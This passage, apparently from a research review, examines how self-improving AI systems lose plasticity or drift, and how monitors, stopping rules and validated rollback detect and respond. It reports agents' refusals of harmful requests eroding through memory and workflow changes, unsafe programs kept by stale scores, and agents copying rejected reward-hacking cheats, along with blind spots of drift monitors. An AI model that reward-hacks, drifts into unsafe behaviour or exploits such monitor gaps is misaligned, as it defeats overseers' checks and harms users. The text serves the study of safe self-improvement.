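In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network on a series of tasks built from 1,000 classes of ImageNet photographs. In each task, the network learned to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. It went through 1,200 training images 250 times and then classified 200 new ones. The tasks did not get harder, so a fall in accuracy meant that the network was learning less well. In early tasks it classified up to 88% of the new images correctly. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can learn only simple rules. With well-chosen settings, accuracy rose over the first tasks before it fell, so early progress did not mean that the network would keep learning.

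In another experiment, where the tasks did get harder, a larger network learned to distinguish 5 classes of image, then 10, and so on up to 100, while still training on the earlier classes. Accuracy would fall as classes were added even in a healthy network, so Dohare and colleagues compared this network with a new one trained from scratch on the same classes. The older network did better at first, but it fell behind after 40 classes and was 5% less accurate at 100. The same comparison would suit a self-improving system whose tasks get harder, although training from scratch takes a lot of compute.

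A network can lose plasticity even if its task never changes. The same researchers trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk on a floor with constant friction. Its average reward rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every attempt. The robot's behaviour affects the data it learns from, so those data can change even if its environment doesn't.

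Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly replaces a few of the network's units, the simple processing elements that make up its layers. After each ordinary update to the weights, the software does three things in every layer:

1. It updates a running estimate of each unit's usefulness, which depends on the size of the unit's output and of its outgoing weights.
2. It exempts units that it replaced recently, since they have not had time to become useful.
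3. Occasionally, it takes the least useful of the remaining units, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero.

The new unit has no effect until training changes its zero weights. The exemption in step 2 protects unproven changes, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive protects low-scoring agents. In the experiment with 100 classes, the software replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512, which eliminated the loss of plasticity. The method also worked best on the ImageNet pairs, though a simple penalty on large weights was enough to keep the network learning there for at least 5,000 tasks. Some standard techniques increased the loss. In a test on scrambled digits, networks trained with Adam, a common method for updating weights, lost plasticity severely.

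When a plateau comes from lost plasticity, ending the whole run would be a false halt, because a fresh network could still learn from the same tasks. It makes more sense to roll back to a version from before the decline or train a new network.

### Loss of plasticity in language models

Most of this evidence comes from small networks that classify images, but Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens per language, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a temporary copy of the model on Vietnamese, a language outside the cycle, and measured how quickly the copy's errors fell.

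Every model eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly. The decline began right after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in a model with 83 million parameters. The largest model at first became better at learning Vietnamese, by more than 1.5%, because the other languages helped. Across all sizes, the decline began at roughly task number

*T* = 1.3 × 10<sup>−5</sup> × *P*<sup>0.827</sup>

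where *P* is the number of parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by about 77%. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the formula gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. An earlier study of ordinary pretraining had found that models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens, which is consistent. But 1 billion is three times the size of the largest model behind the formula, and the fit was imperfect even within the tested range.

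The three models that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested lost plasticity even when all eight languages were mixed together, so abrupt switches between languages were not the only cause. It took 475 billion tokens of mixed text for a model with 27 million parameters to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it was at its first test, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) also found less loss when tasks changed gradually. A self-improving system that changes direction slowly may therefore keep its ability to learn for longer.

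### Drops that reverse

Designers often use a patience rule, which stops training after *k* steps without a new best score. This works well if long declines are usually permanent, but in several well-studied cases they aren't.

One case is the stability gap, a sharp fall in performance on old tasks just after a switch to a new one, followed by at least partial recovery. De Lange and colleagues found it when they repeated the digit experiment with replay, in which every update also includes stored examples from earlier tasks. They trained the network on each pair of digits for about 500 iterations. Its average low in accuracy on earlier pairs was 73.0% when they tested it at every iteration but 91.3% when they tested it every 100 iterations, so most of the fall and recovery took place between the less frequent tests.

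The gap arises because the network makes almost no errors on the stored examples when it switches tasks, so they barely influence the first updates. Those updates damage its performance on the old tasks. The network then makes errors on the stored examples again and relearns them. Storing more examples does not prevent this. In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) kept all the old data in a test with rotated digits and 2,000 iterations per task. Average accuracy on earlier tasks still dipped to 86.7%, although the network finished at 97.5% across all tasks.

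The size of a drop in accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will last. In a harder test with photographs, De Lange and colleagues found that accuracy on earlier tasks fell to zero both with and without replay, but only the network with replay recovered. A bigger change of task can also cause a much deeper drop with little lasting loss. When they increased the rotation between successive digit tasks from 10 to 80 degrees, the lowest accuracy fell by 25 points, but final accuracy fell by less than 7.

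Language models show a similar pattern. *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (2024) describes models trained further on medical text. Their scores on medical tasks first dropped and then rose, while their errors in predicting medical text fell steadily. A patience rule based on the task scores could have stopped the training during the dip, but one based on prediction errors would have let it continue.

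The longest delays come from grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and learns the general rule much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small network on half of all possible problems in division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic with only 97 numbers. The network answered nearly all the training problems correctly in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of learning the rule until step 100,000 and was almost perfect only after close to a million steps.

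The same run is an example of epoch-wise double descent, in which the error on unseen data falls, rises and then falls again as the model makes more passes (epochs) through the training data. The loss on the unseen problems, a measure of error that also reflects the model's confidence, rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 and then fell again.

The table compares these runs with the robot's, which never recovered.

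| Run | Score the rule watches | Period of decline or recovery | Effect of a patience rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit pairs with replay | Accuracy on earlier pairs | Mostly within 100 iterations of a switch | Probable false halt if *k* is 10 |
| Division modulo 97 | Loss on unseen problems | Steps 100 to 100,000, then a slow second descent | False halt if *k* is below about 100,000 |
| Robot on a constant floor | Reward | From about 3 million steps onwards | Correct halt |

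A longer wait would not solve the problem. In the digit experiment, accuracy on earlier pairs often failed to return to its previous best, so a rule that required a new best could stop a useful run no matter how long it waited. A rule that allowed a specified loss, such as five points, would suit that case better. In the division run, the rule would have had to wait about 1,000 times as long as the network took to reach its first low point. At the same ratio, a rule applied to the robot would have waited 3 billion steps, 60 times the length of the experiment.

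Waiting also does not always lead to improvement. Power and colleagues' network never learned one arithmetic operation, even when trained on 95% of the problems. They stopped those runs after 100,000 steps, about when the division network was starting to improve, so nobody knows whether more training would have helped. The long delays occurred mainly when the network had barely enough training data. With more data, accuracy on the training and unseen problems rose more closely together.

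In *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, Stephenson and Lee (2021) trained image classifiers with between 0% and 10% of the labels randomly changed. Double descent appeared only in the larger networks and only when more than about 2.5% of the labels were wrong. When many labels were wrong, the second descent never reached as low an error as the first, so stopping early was correct. A patience rule therefore caused a false halt only at intermediate levels of noise.

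The designer can sometimes remove the misleading rise in test error. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, attribute double descent to different parts of a network learning at different times. When they adjusted the update size for each layer, the second descent disappeared and early stopping worked significantly better.

It is less clear how often such delays occur in large language models. These models train on most of their text only once, as *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out, so the original definition of grokking does not apply directly. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) found a related delay in models with 35 million to 130 million parameters. The models first mastered grammatical examples that their training text had already covered, and mastered others later.

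### Hidden knowledge and erased knowledge

A language model can seem to forget facts that it still stores. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) identified facts that a model with about 1 billion parameters knew, then trained it only on new ones. Some of the new facts were about invented people with randomly chosen employers and cities. Recall of the old facts collapsed while the model had learned almost none of the new ones, recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined. The model never saw the old facts again, so they must have survived the collapse.

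The proposed explanation has three steps:

1. The new answers differ from the old ones, so early training moves the internal representations of all facts, old and new, towards the new answers. The old facts are still distinct from one another, but the new answers now outrank the correct ones.
2. This common shift cannot help the model choose among the new answers, so it has to learn each new fact separately. The network also keeps the overall size of each representation fixed, so a large shift leaves little room for what distinguishes one fact from another. Training therefore reverses the shift, and the old facts return.
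3. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact accumulate and gradually erase it.

When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, the old facts never came back by themselves. The common shift remained useful here because, for example, a car model suggests a carmaker. When Palit and colleagues removed one component from each change in the weights, most of the old facts returned. So even when recall drops and never recovers by itself, little may have been erased.

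These results also suggest that a patience rule should consider more than the number of steps. It could wait until the system has learned a certain share of the new task. In a smaller model, changing the training settings changed the number of steps to the low point by a factor of three, but the low point always came at nearly the same accuracy on the new facts. The right share would vary, though, because the low point came later in learning when there were fewer new facts.

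### Testing a network during training

Briefly retraining a copy of the network is the most direct way to find out whether an old skill survives. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one. The researchers then retrained the model for one pass through half the old data and tested it on the other half. Accuracy recovered, and they concluded that the knowledge had survived.

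This test is convincing for separate facts, because a model cannot infer facts about one group of people from facts about another. Brief retraining might teach a general skill such as arithmetic again, so a designer should give the same retraining to a model that never had the skill, for comparison. The test also cannot predict whether a skill will return without help. Palit and colleagues recovered facts by editing the weights, and the test would probably classify those facts as intact, even though ordinary training never restored them.

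Other measures concern the ability to learn something new. One is the share of inactive units, which produce little or no output. Another is the effective rank of the internal representation, roughly the number of independent features that it uses:

effective rank = exp(−Σ<sub>k</sub> *p*<sub>k</sub> ln *p*<sub>k</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>k</sub> is feature *k*'s share of the total strength of all features. The effective rank is 100 if 100 features are equally strong, and 1 if a single feature has all the strength.

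Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, tested how well these measures predict a network's ability to learn. They saved many versions of small networks during long training runs and measured how much each could reduce its error on a task in 100 further steps. For every pair of versions, they checked whether a measure correctly predicted which would improve more. Guessing would be right half the time. They also proposed a measure, optimization readiness, which is high when the updates a new task calls for are strong and consistent from one batch of examples to the next.

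| Measure | Correct predictions, slowly changing inputs | Correct predictions, scrambled digits |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization readiness | 98% | 90% |
| Effective rank | 70% | 87% |
| Share of active units | 68% | 39% |

The share of active units did worse than guessing on the scrambled digits, so a rule that halted training when units became inactive would often have stopped the wrong run. The measure was also unreliable in language models. In Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' 12-million-parameter model, the share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle while learning continued to get worse. Dohare and colleagues found that Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, increased the loss of plasticity without much change in the number of inactive units or the effective rank.

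Effective rank has a better record. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) reports that it ordered several training methods correctly on the ImageNet pairs. But Wang and colleagues prove that a network whose representation has a high rank can still be completely unable to learn a particular task. With 100 possible inputs, the rank can be 98 even though the representation lacks the distinction on which the task entirely depends.

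Optimization readiness avoids this problem because it uses the new task's correct answers, but it therefore requires knowing the next task. Its high accuracy comes from tests on tiny networks, one with ten hidden units. Accuracy fell on the scrambled digits when the researchers had fewer examples for estimating readiness.

The speed at which a model learns a new task, such as Vietnamese, measures plasticity directly and requires no theory of why plasticity is lost. It reveals a loss only after the loss has begun, and nobody has established how well it predicts later learning. In the experiment by Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, testing added 5 billion tokens for every 40 billion of ordinary training. The result also depended on which language the model had just studied. English made Vietnamese easier to learn and Japanese made it harder, and these effects often hid the loss of plasticity.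 In a self-improving system, a slow result could likewise reflect the system's most recent work rather than a loss of plasticity.

### When the system chooses its own tasks

In most of these experiments, the researchers decide what each task is and when it begins. Dohare and colleagues reset the network's output layer at the start of each ImageNet pair, which they acknowledge gives the network information about the timing. Knowing the timing makes a stability gap easier to recognise, because a drop just after a switch is more likely to reverse. A self-improving system may change its focus without any signal of the change. A concept-drift detector might show that the data had changed, but not whether the system's old skills would return.

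Researchers in these studies also have a test for every old task. A system that chooses what to learn may acquire a skill that nobody thought to test, and nobody would notice if it lost that skill. It may also have good reason to abandon a skill, such as when a new tool makes it obsolete. Continual-learning studies usually count any fall in old-task accuracy as harm, so they provide no way to distinguish useful forgetting from damage.

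Loss of plasticity, as measured in these studies, occurs in a network's weights. Robeyns and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues kept the language models in their coding agents fixed, so any loss of earlier abilities had to come from changes to the surrounding software, and an archive can restore earlier versions of that software exactly. For systems that change their own weights, the simulated robot is the closest comparison here because its behaviour affected the data it learned from. But researchers chose its task and reward, whereas the models trained on their own majority votes could also corrupt the score used to train them.

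## Trials of drift monitors and of the response to an alarm

Restoring an earlier version from an archive requires an alarm and then a choice of which version to run. Researchers have begun to test both steps on language-model systems that revise their own answers, prompts or code. So far, they have tested the choice of version more carefully than the alarm.

### SAHOO's drift index

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a language model that repeatedly revises its answer to a task. In each cycle, the software scores the latest answer and prompts the model for a better one. It also calculates a Goal Drift Index, a weighted average of four signals on a scale from 0 to 1. The software always compares the latest answer with the model's first, so many small changes can add up to a large reading.

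| Signal | What it compares | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | The meaning of the answers, as a distance between numerical representations of them | 0.38 |
| Distributional | The spread of recent answers and of early ones | 0.29 |
| Structural | Length, number of lines, lists and blocks of code | 0.21 |
| Lexical | How often each word occurs | 0.12 |

The weights and the alarm threshold come from a small calibration set, in which people had labelled the answers that drifted. The threshold was 0.44 for all three types of task in the study. A run stops as soon as one of five things happens:

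- The quality score changes by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row.
- The estimated risk of regression, meaning a fall well below the best quality so far, exceeds its threshold.
- The latest answer satisfies none of the task's constraints, such as being valid code.
- The run reaches its maximum length, which was 20 cycles.
- The drift index exceeds its threshold.

To estimate the risk of regression, the software fits a straight line to past quality scores and predicts the next one. Suppose the best score so far is 0.80, the line predicts 0.78, scores typically vary by 0.04, and a regression is a fall of more than 0.05 from the best score. The risk is then 23%, far below the study's threshold of about 80%.

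Like any rule based on the size of a change, the drift index doesn't distinguish improvement from deterioration. In an invented example, a model first answers a programming task with a one-line guess and later writes a complete, correct function. If the semantic signal is 0.1, the distributional 0.45, the structural 1 and the lexical 0.6, the index is 0.45 and the run stops. Changing one correct number in an answer to a wrong one, while keeping the wording and layout, would barely raise the index. Sahoo and colleagues also point out that if the original model is misaligned, the index measures only how far later versions have moved from that bad starting point.

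### Results that do not add up

Sahoo and colleagues tested the monitor with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 63 tasks of each type.

| Tasks | Quality at start | Quality at end | Relative gain | Mean drift index | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 18.3% | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 16.8% | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 3.8% | 0.354 | 170 |

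More than half of the violations were fabrications. The study had no runs without the monitor, so the monitor may have contributed little to the gains. Sahoo and colleagues call the comparison with unmonitored runs "implicit" and suggest that such runs would probably drift more. They don't report a false-halt rate or how often each of the five conditions ended a run.

Their reported rates of convergence, the first stopping condition, contradict each other. One passage gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% but the count as 173 of 189, which is 91.5%. Another passage also gives 91.5%, while a figure caption agrees with 27.5%.

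Sahoo and colleagues report a total of 3,780 cycles, exactly 20 for each of the 189 tasks, and this total fits neither version. If 173 tasks had stopped after the reported average of 8.2 cycles and the other 16 had continued to the limit of 20, the total would be about 1,740. If only 27.5% of the tasks had stopped early, it would be about 3,170.

The reported results contain other inconsistencies. One task supposedly had 117 regressions, although no run could last more than 20 cycles. The 16 tasks that reached the 20-cycle limit supposedly crossed a threshold after 4.5 cycles on average, and the rules should have stopped them at that point.

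The software may have recorded when each condition was met but let the runs continue. If so, the study's records could still be used to calculate a false-halt rate, by checking how often quality rose after the cycle at which a rule should have ended the run. The published results provide almost no evidence about whether the stopping conditions work.

### Change is not failure

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) reports the error rates missing from SAHOO, but for a different monitor. This monitor watches programs that play video games or adjust the computing resources of an online service. During normal runs, it records the usual ranges of general statistics, such as how often each kind of object appears or moves. It raises an alarm when the statistics in a later run fall outside those ranges. It also tracks how often the program succeeds.

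| Basis of the alarm | Alarms when conditions changed and the program failed | Alarms when conditions changed and the program still worked | Alarms when nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General statistics | 94% | 71% | 2.6% |
| Success count | 65% | 10% | 0.9% |

The general statistics detect change well but are poor at distinguishing harmful changes from harmless ones. If one change in ten makes the program fail, an alarm from the general statistics is right 13% of the time, and an alarm from the success count is right 42% of the time. Halting at an alarm from the general statistics is therefore worthwhile only if a missed failure is at least about seven times as bad as a false halt. For an alarm from the success count, the threshold is about 1.4 times, but the success count misses 35% of failures.

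SAHOO's drift index is closer to the general statistics, because it measures how different an answer is, not whether it is worse. Its false-halt rate could be just as high, but nobody has measured it.

### Safety lost through self-improvement

A success count has its own blind spot, because an agent can become less safe while it gets better at its tasks. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this kind of unintended harm "misevolution". They looked for it in four parts of an agent:

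- Memory: a coding agent worked on software-repair problems for three rounds and stored the strategies it had learned. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, compared with 99.4% before.
- Workflow: a program optimised the sequence of steps that an agent used for programming. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow wrote three answers and combined them, and this step tended to favour the most detailed answer, even when the detail made it more harmful.
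- Tools: eight language models each wrote a tool for a harmless task and then faced a similar task with a security risk. On average, they acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. When agents considered outside software with hidden malicious code, the best of six models refused it only 7.3% of the time.
- Model: every model tested after training on tasks it had generated itself was less safe than before.

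The tool results are failure rates, not measured declines, so they don't show that self-improvement made the agents worse. The memory and workflow results are stronger evidence because they compare the same language model before and after the change.

The speed of the decline varied. Two models that trained themselves for 200 steps became less safe gradually, which a test for a slow trend might detect. A customer-service agent with a growing memory seemed stable for 50 rounds, with no trend to detect, and then became unsafe by round 60. Between those rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Shao and colleagues tested this agent every 10 rounds, so a rule based on their tests could have reacted up to 10 rounds late.

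Simple remedies reversed only part of the drop in refusals. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. A safety instruction in the workflow raised them from 5.6% to 13.1%. Removing the memory may work better, though it would also discard any useful lessons. In 40 test cases where the researchers wrote the stored experiences, seven models acted against the interests of users or businesses 71.8% of the time on average, but never did so without the memory.

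### A prompt optimiser that kept overcorrecting

In a study at Massachusetts General Hospital, the failure showed up in the task itself. In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) used a system called Pythia to improve a language model's prompts for finding three symptoms in doctors' notes. In each of seven iterations, Pythia examined the model's mistakes on 200 development notes and rewrote the prompt. The researchers then tested the prompt on 200 other notes.

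They measured performance by F1, which is high only if the model finds most of the real cases and most of the notes it flags are real cases. A perfect score is 1.

| Symptom | Share of notes | F1, first iteration | F1, seventh iteration | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.76 (sixth iteration) |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.72 (first iteration) |
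| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.44 (second iteration) |

For every symptom, the final prompt was worse than the starting prompt. For shortness of breath, the score fell from its peak to 0.41 in a single iteration, so a run that ended one iteration earlier would have looked like a success.

Cagan and colleagues conclude that the damage was greater for rarer symptoms. The final scores don't quite fit this, since the relative loss was 45% for shortness of breath and only 17% for chest pain. But the swings were widest for brain fog, where the share of real cases found ranged from 0% to 100%. Only about six of the 200 test notes mentioned it, so each case changed that share by 17 percentage points. In two iterations, the model found no cases, but a stopping rule based on accuracy would not have been triggered, because almost all the notes were negative and 95–97% of the model's answers were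 still correct.

Pythia already had a form of rollback. When a new prompt scored lower on the development notes, the system returned to the previous prompt and used the failed one as an example of what to avoid. The researchers then tried two more remedies. In one, a guiding agent monitored the scores and ordered a change of direction when they stopped improving. In the other, a selector picked the prompt with the best development score after all seven iterations.

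| Symptom | F1 with the guiding agent | F1 with the selector |
|---|---|---|
| Shortness of breath | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Chest pain | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Brain fog | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The selector worked better, but it chose the first iteration for all three symptoms. Stopping after one iteration would have produced the same prompts with much less computation. The study therefore supports keeping early versions but doesn't show that continuing the run was useful. The selector also missed the much better second prompt for brain fog, probably because the development notes contained so few cases.

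Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), the research group's own summary, goes further and recommends letting a chaotic process run, then picking the best outcome. It also says the guiding agent made the swings stronger, but the paper reports that the agent reduced them on the development notes while making the prompts fit those notes too closely. Letting the process run did no harm in this study, where doctors had already labelled every note, but it is much riskier when each version goes into use as soon as it passes the gate.

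### Old scores after the rules change

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied that riskier case in simulation. Their programs handle requests for protected actions, such as reading private data, while a language model repeatedly rewrites them to make them cheaper. The first program, called the founder, is correct. In each generation of the main experiments, the model writes two new versions, and the gate tests them along with the current one. A separate record shows what each program did, so a program can't count as fully correct by refusing every request.

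One of their examples shows how a useful change can become harmful:

1. The founder checks permission before every action. A check costs 12 units, while the action itself costs one.
2. A rewritten program remembers the result of each check and repeats the check only if the version number of the user's access token has changed. It passes every test and costs less to run.
3. The service then introduces delegated permission, which depends on someone else's permission. When that other permission ends, the user's token keeps the same version number.
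4. The rewritten program continues to act without permission. The founder remains correct because it still checks every time.

The rewrite was an improvement under the old rules, so the gate correctly accepted it. New tests revealed the problem, but the program sometimes remained in use.

Zhang and colleagues ran 48 histories with search software from OpenEvolve, an open-source system for evolving programs, and from the Darwin Gödel Machine. The proposer was either GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zhang's team changed the rules after eight iterations. When the software continued to rank programs by their old scores, it kept an unsafe program through iteration 100 in 22 of the 48 histories. All 22 of those archives also contained a correct program.

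In one history, an unsafe program from iteration 3 had a stored score of 0.108 but scored zero on the new tests. The old score kept it in first place, even though correct programs from iterations 9 and 13 were already in the archive. When the researchers updated the scores, the software switched to the program from iteration 13 before the proposer had written any new code.

They compared the two approaches after 60 iterations. They also tested the final programs on combinations of events not used in the search.

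| Scores used to choose programs | Unsafe, main tests | Fully correct, main tests | Unsafe, new combinations | Fully correct, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | 22 of 48 | 7 of 48 | 25 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Updated scores | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 43 of 48 |

Updating the scores fixed the problem that the tests could detect. One of the three remaining unsafe programs stored a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. Checking request A updated the shared number, which made an outdated decision about request B look current. No test in the main set mixed requests in that way.

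A related experiment with 72 histories shows that the decision to put a program into use needs the new tests. Retesting only the programs that the proposer was about to edit left 22 unsafe programs in use at the end. Retesting only the programs about to go into use left none, but required 23% more test runs. Iacob and colleagues' system, which erases old scores whenever its evaluator changes, follows the same principle.

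All 22 failures in the 48 histories came from the 24 that used GPT-5.6 Sol, but this doesn't make it the worse proposer in general. In a separate task based on Casbin, a real access-control library, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the programs that became unsafe.

### When every candidate fails

Up-to-date tests don't help if the gate has no rule for a generation in which nothing passes. Many gates then keep the incumbent by default, even though it has just failed. This default is sensible when the gate is only comparing scores and the incumbent does no worse than the alternatives, but when the incumbent has failed a test, it lets a known failure continue.

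Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect with 42 programs that had already failed. For each one, they applied two rules to the same proposals and test results. All the proposals failed in six cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and in eight with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In all 14 cases, keeping the incumbent left the program unsafe, while restoring the founder made it safe.

That result follows almost directly from the rules, so how often the situation arises matters more. In another experiment, with 198 histories, unsafe programs remained in use for 346 generations after full testing had begun. Each time, the gate had rejected every candidate, so the same code kept running. Qwen3 Coder, a smaller open model, was the proposer in 345 of these generations. A better proposer makes a deadlock less likely, but a rule for dealing with it is still needed.

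There are four obvious rules:

- Keep the incumbent.
- Restore the founder.
- Use validated rollback, which tests archived versions under the current rules, restores one that passes and pauses if none does.
- Pause until a new version passes.

Restoring the founder is safe only while the founder remains valid. In one experiment with 24 histories, a new requirement for receipts made every existing program incorrect, including the founder, so restoring it would have continued the violation. The proposer found a correct replacement within one generation in 23 histories and within two in the other. Pausing therefore lost one generation of service across all 24 histories, while keeping the incumbent allowed one generation of unsafe behaviour.

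Rollback without fresh tests is unreliable for the same reason. In the experiment with 72 histories, Zhang and colleagues took the latest program from each archive that had passed all the old tests and checked it against the new rules. Of these programs, 37 were fully correct, 20 were unsafe and 15 made other mistakes, such as refusing permitted requests.

Validated rollback still allowed the programs to improve. In the largest experiment, all 288 histories that used it ended with a fully correct program, and running costs were 43.5% lower than the founder's on average. In histories that kept the incumbent and started with less thorough tests, running costs fell by 60.9%, but only 193 of the 288 ended with a fully correct program. Some of the extra savings came from skipping necessary checks. Full testing from the start did as well as validated rollback, with 288 correct programs and savings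 of 43.4%.

These savings leave out the cost of testing. When each version handled only one batch before the next replaced it, testing cost more than the better programs saved. With 100 batches per version, validated rollback's total cost, including tests, was 35% below the founder's.

### What a false halt costs under each rule

Zhang and colleagues assumed their tests were correct, so they did not measure false halts. But their four rules would respond very differently if a faulty test rejected a good incumbent.

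Suppose the founder costs 100 units a day to run and the incumbent costs 57, close to the average saving in the study. An archived version that passes the current tests costs 65, and finding it takes 2 units of testing. A day of service is worth 300 units. If a missed failure costs 1,000 units, the cost rule gives these thresholds for a false alarm that lasts one day:

| Response | Cost of the false halt | Worth using if the chance of a real failure exceeds |
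|---|---|---|
| Keep the incumbent | 0 | Not applicable, since the failure would continue |
| Restore the founder | 43 | 4.1% |
| Validated rollback | 10 | 1.0% |
| Pause | 243 | 19.5% |

Keeping the incumbent after every alarm avoids losses from false alarms, but it also ignores the real ones. Restoring the founder gives up every saving made since the run began, so a false alarm loses more as the system improves. Validated rollback gives up only the difference between the incumbent and the best archived version that passes validation. A designer with a good archive can therefore tolerate a much more sensitive alarm than one who can only shut the service down.

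Whether rollback causes little disruption depends on which programs the faulty test rejects. If it wrongly rejects a method that most archived versions share, the system may have to return to a much older version or pause. Testing the archive on the day the rules change, before any alarm, would show how many usable versions are left.

The proposer can keep working while an older program handles requests, and it doesn't have to start from the program in use. Zhang and colleagues had three weaker models repair the 42 failed programs for six generations. When the models edited the failed code, 14 programs were still unsafe at the end, compared with only one when they edited the founder. The starting point made almost no difference with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

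A run that ends well may still have done harm along the way. In the deadlock experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished with a correct program in all 66 of its histories, but an unsafe program had been in use at some point in 39 of them. A study that checked only the final versions would have counted no missed failures.

The results may not apply to other systems, because the tasks had exact rules about permission, the founder was correct at the start, and the proposer never changed. A similar loop on airline and retail customer service showed no sign that six generations of changes made unauthorised actions more frequent. If a system's aim is harder to specify, there may be no founder that everyone agrees is correct and no test that can certify an archived version.

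### Rejected cheats can still spread

Taking a bad version out of use may not be enough if other agents can still read it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule against cheating. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In a later one, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the team's shared record still cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. When the record had no labels, a warning from an honest teammate in the team chat reduced copying from 54 of 84 agents to 18. Most of the experiments used a single model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the tests it took, so the rates will vary between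 systems. The same risk could arise in a self-improving system whose proposer reads the archive, as Robeyns and colleagues' agent does, because a rejected exploit left there is also a worked example. Hiding such entries from the proposer is an obvious precaution, though Vaid did not test whether it stops the spread.

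## Change detection in deployed systems

Operators of spam filters, credit models and price forecasts monitored for change long before agents began to rewrite their own code. Their models usually stay the same until someone retrains them, while the data keep changing. Older monitoring methods check for any change, while newer ones check whether the model has become worse, which is closer to what a stopping rule must detect.

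### Two drift detectors

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, describe a method known as DDM, which watches a model's error rate. After each prediction, the software learns the right answer and does four things:

1. It updates *p*, the share of the *i* predictions so far that were wrong, and the standard deviation *s* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*i*).
2. If *p* + *s* is the lowest so far, it stores the two values as *p*<sub>min</sub> and *s*<sub>min</sub>.
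3. If *p* + *s* reaches *p*<sub>min</sub> + 2*s*<sub>min</sub>, it issues a warning and starts to save examples.
4. If *p* + *s* reaches *p*<sub>min</sub> + 3*s*<sub>min</sub>, it declares drift and trains a new model on the examples saved since the warning.

If the error rate falls back after a warning, the software treats the warning as a false alarm and keeps the model.

DDM assumes that the right answers arrive promptly, that errors are independent, and that a learning model's error rate falls as long as the data are stable. It measures its margin of three standard deviations from the lowest error rate recorded so far and checks it after every example, so random variation has many opportunities to cause an alarm. Gama and colleagues found no false alarms on census data collected at a single point in time and took this as evidence of robustness, but later tests have been less favourable.

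*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, which keeps a window of recent results, such as 0 for each correct prediction and 1 for each error, and automatically adjusts the window's length.

1. The software adds the latest result to the window.
2. It splits the window into an older and a newer part, in many different places, and compares the average of the two parts each time.
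3. If the averages at any split differ by more than chance should allow, it reports a change and drops the oldest results. Otherwise the window keeps growing.

In the simplest version, the difference has to reach

ε = √[ln(4*n*/δ) / (2*m*)], where 1/*m* = 1/*n*<sub>0</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>1</sub>

Here *n*<sub>0</sub> and *n*<sub>1</sub> are the numbers of results in the two parts, *n* is their sum, and a smaller δ makes false alarms rarer. Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on the rates of false alarms and missed changes. The proofs require independent results within a known range. The method can monitor any such measurement, not just errors, but it detects only changes in the average.

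The two detectors treat old data differently. Suppose a model's error rate has been 10% and suddenly rises to 30%. If errors arrive at exactly these rates and δ is 0.002, the detectors need roughly this many new results to raise an alarm:

| Stable results before the change | DDM | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 225 |
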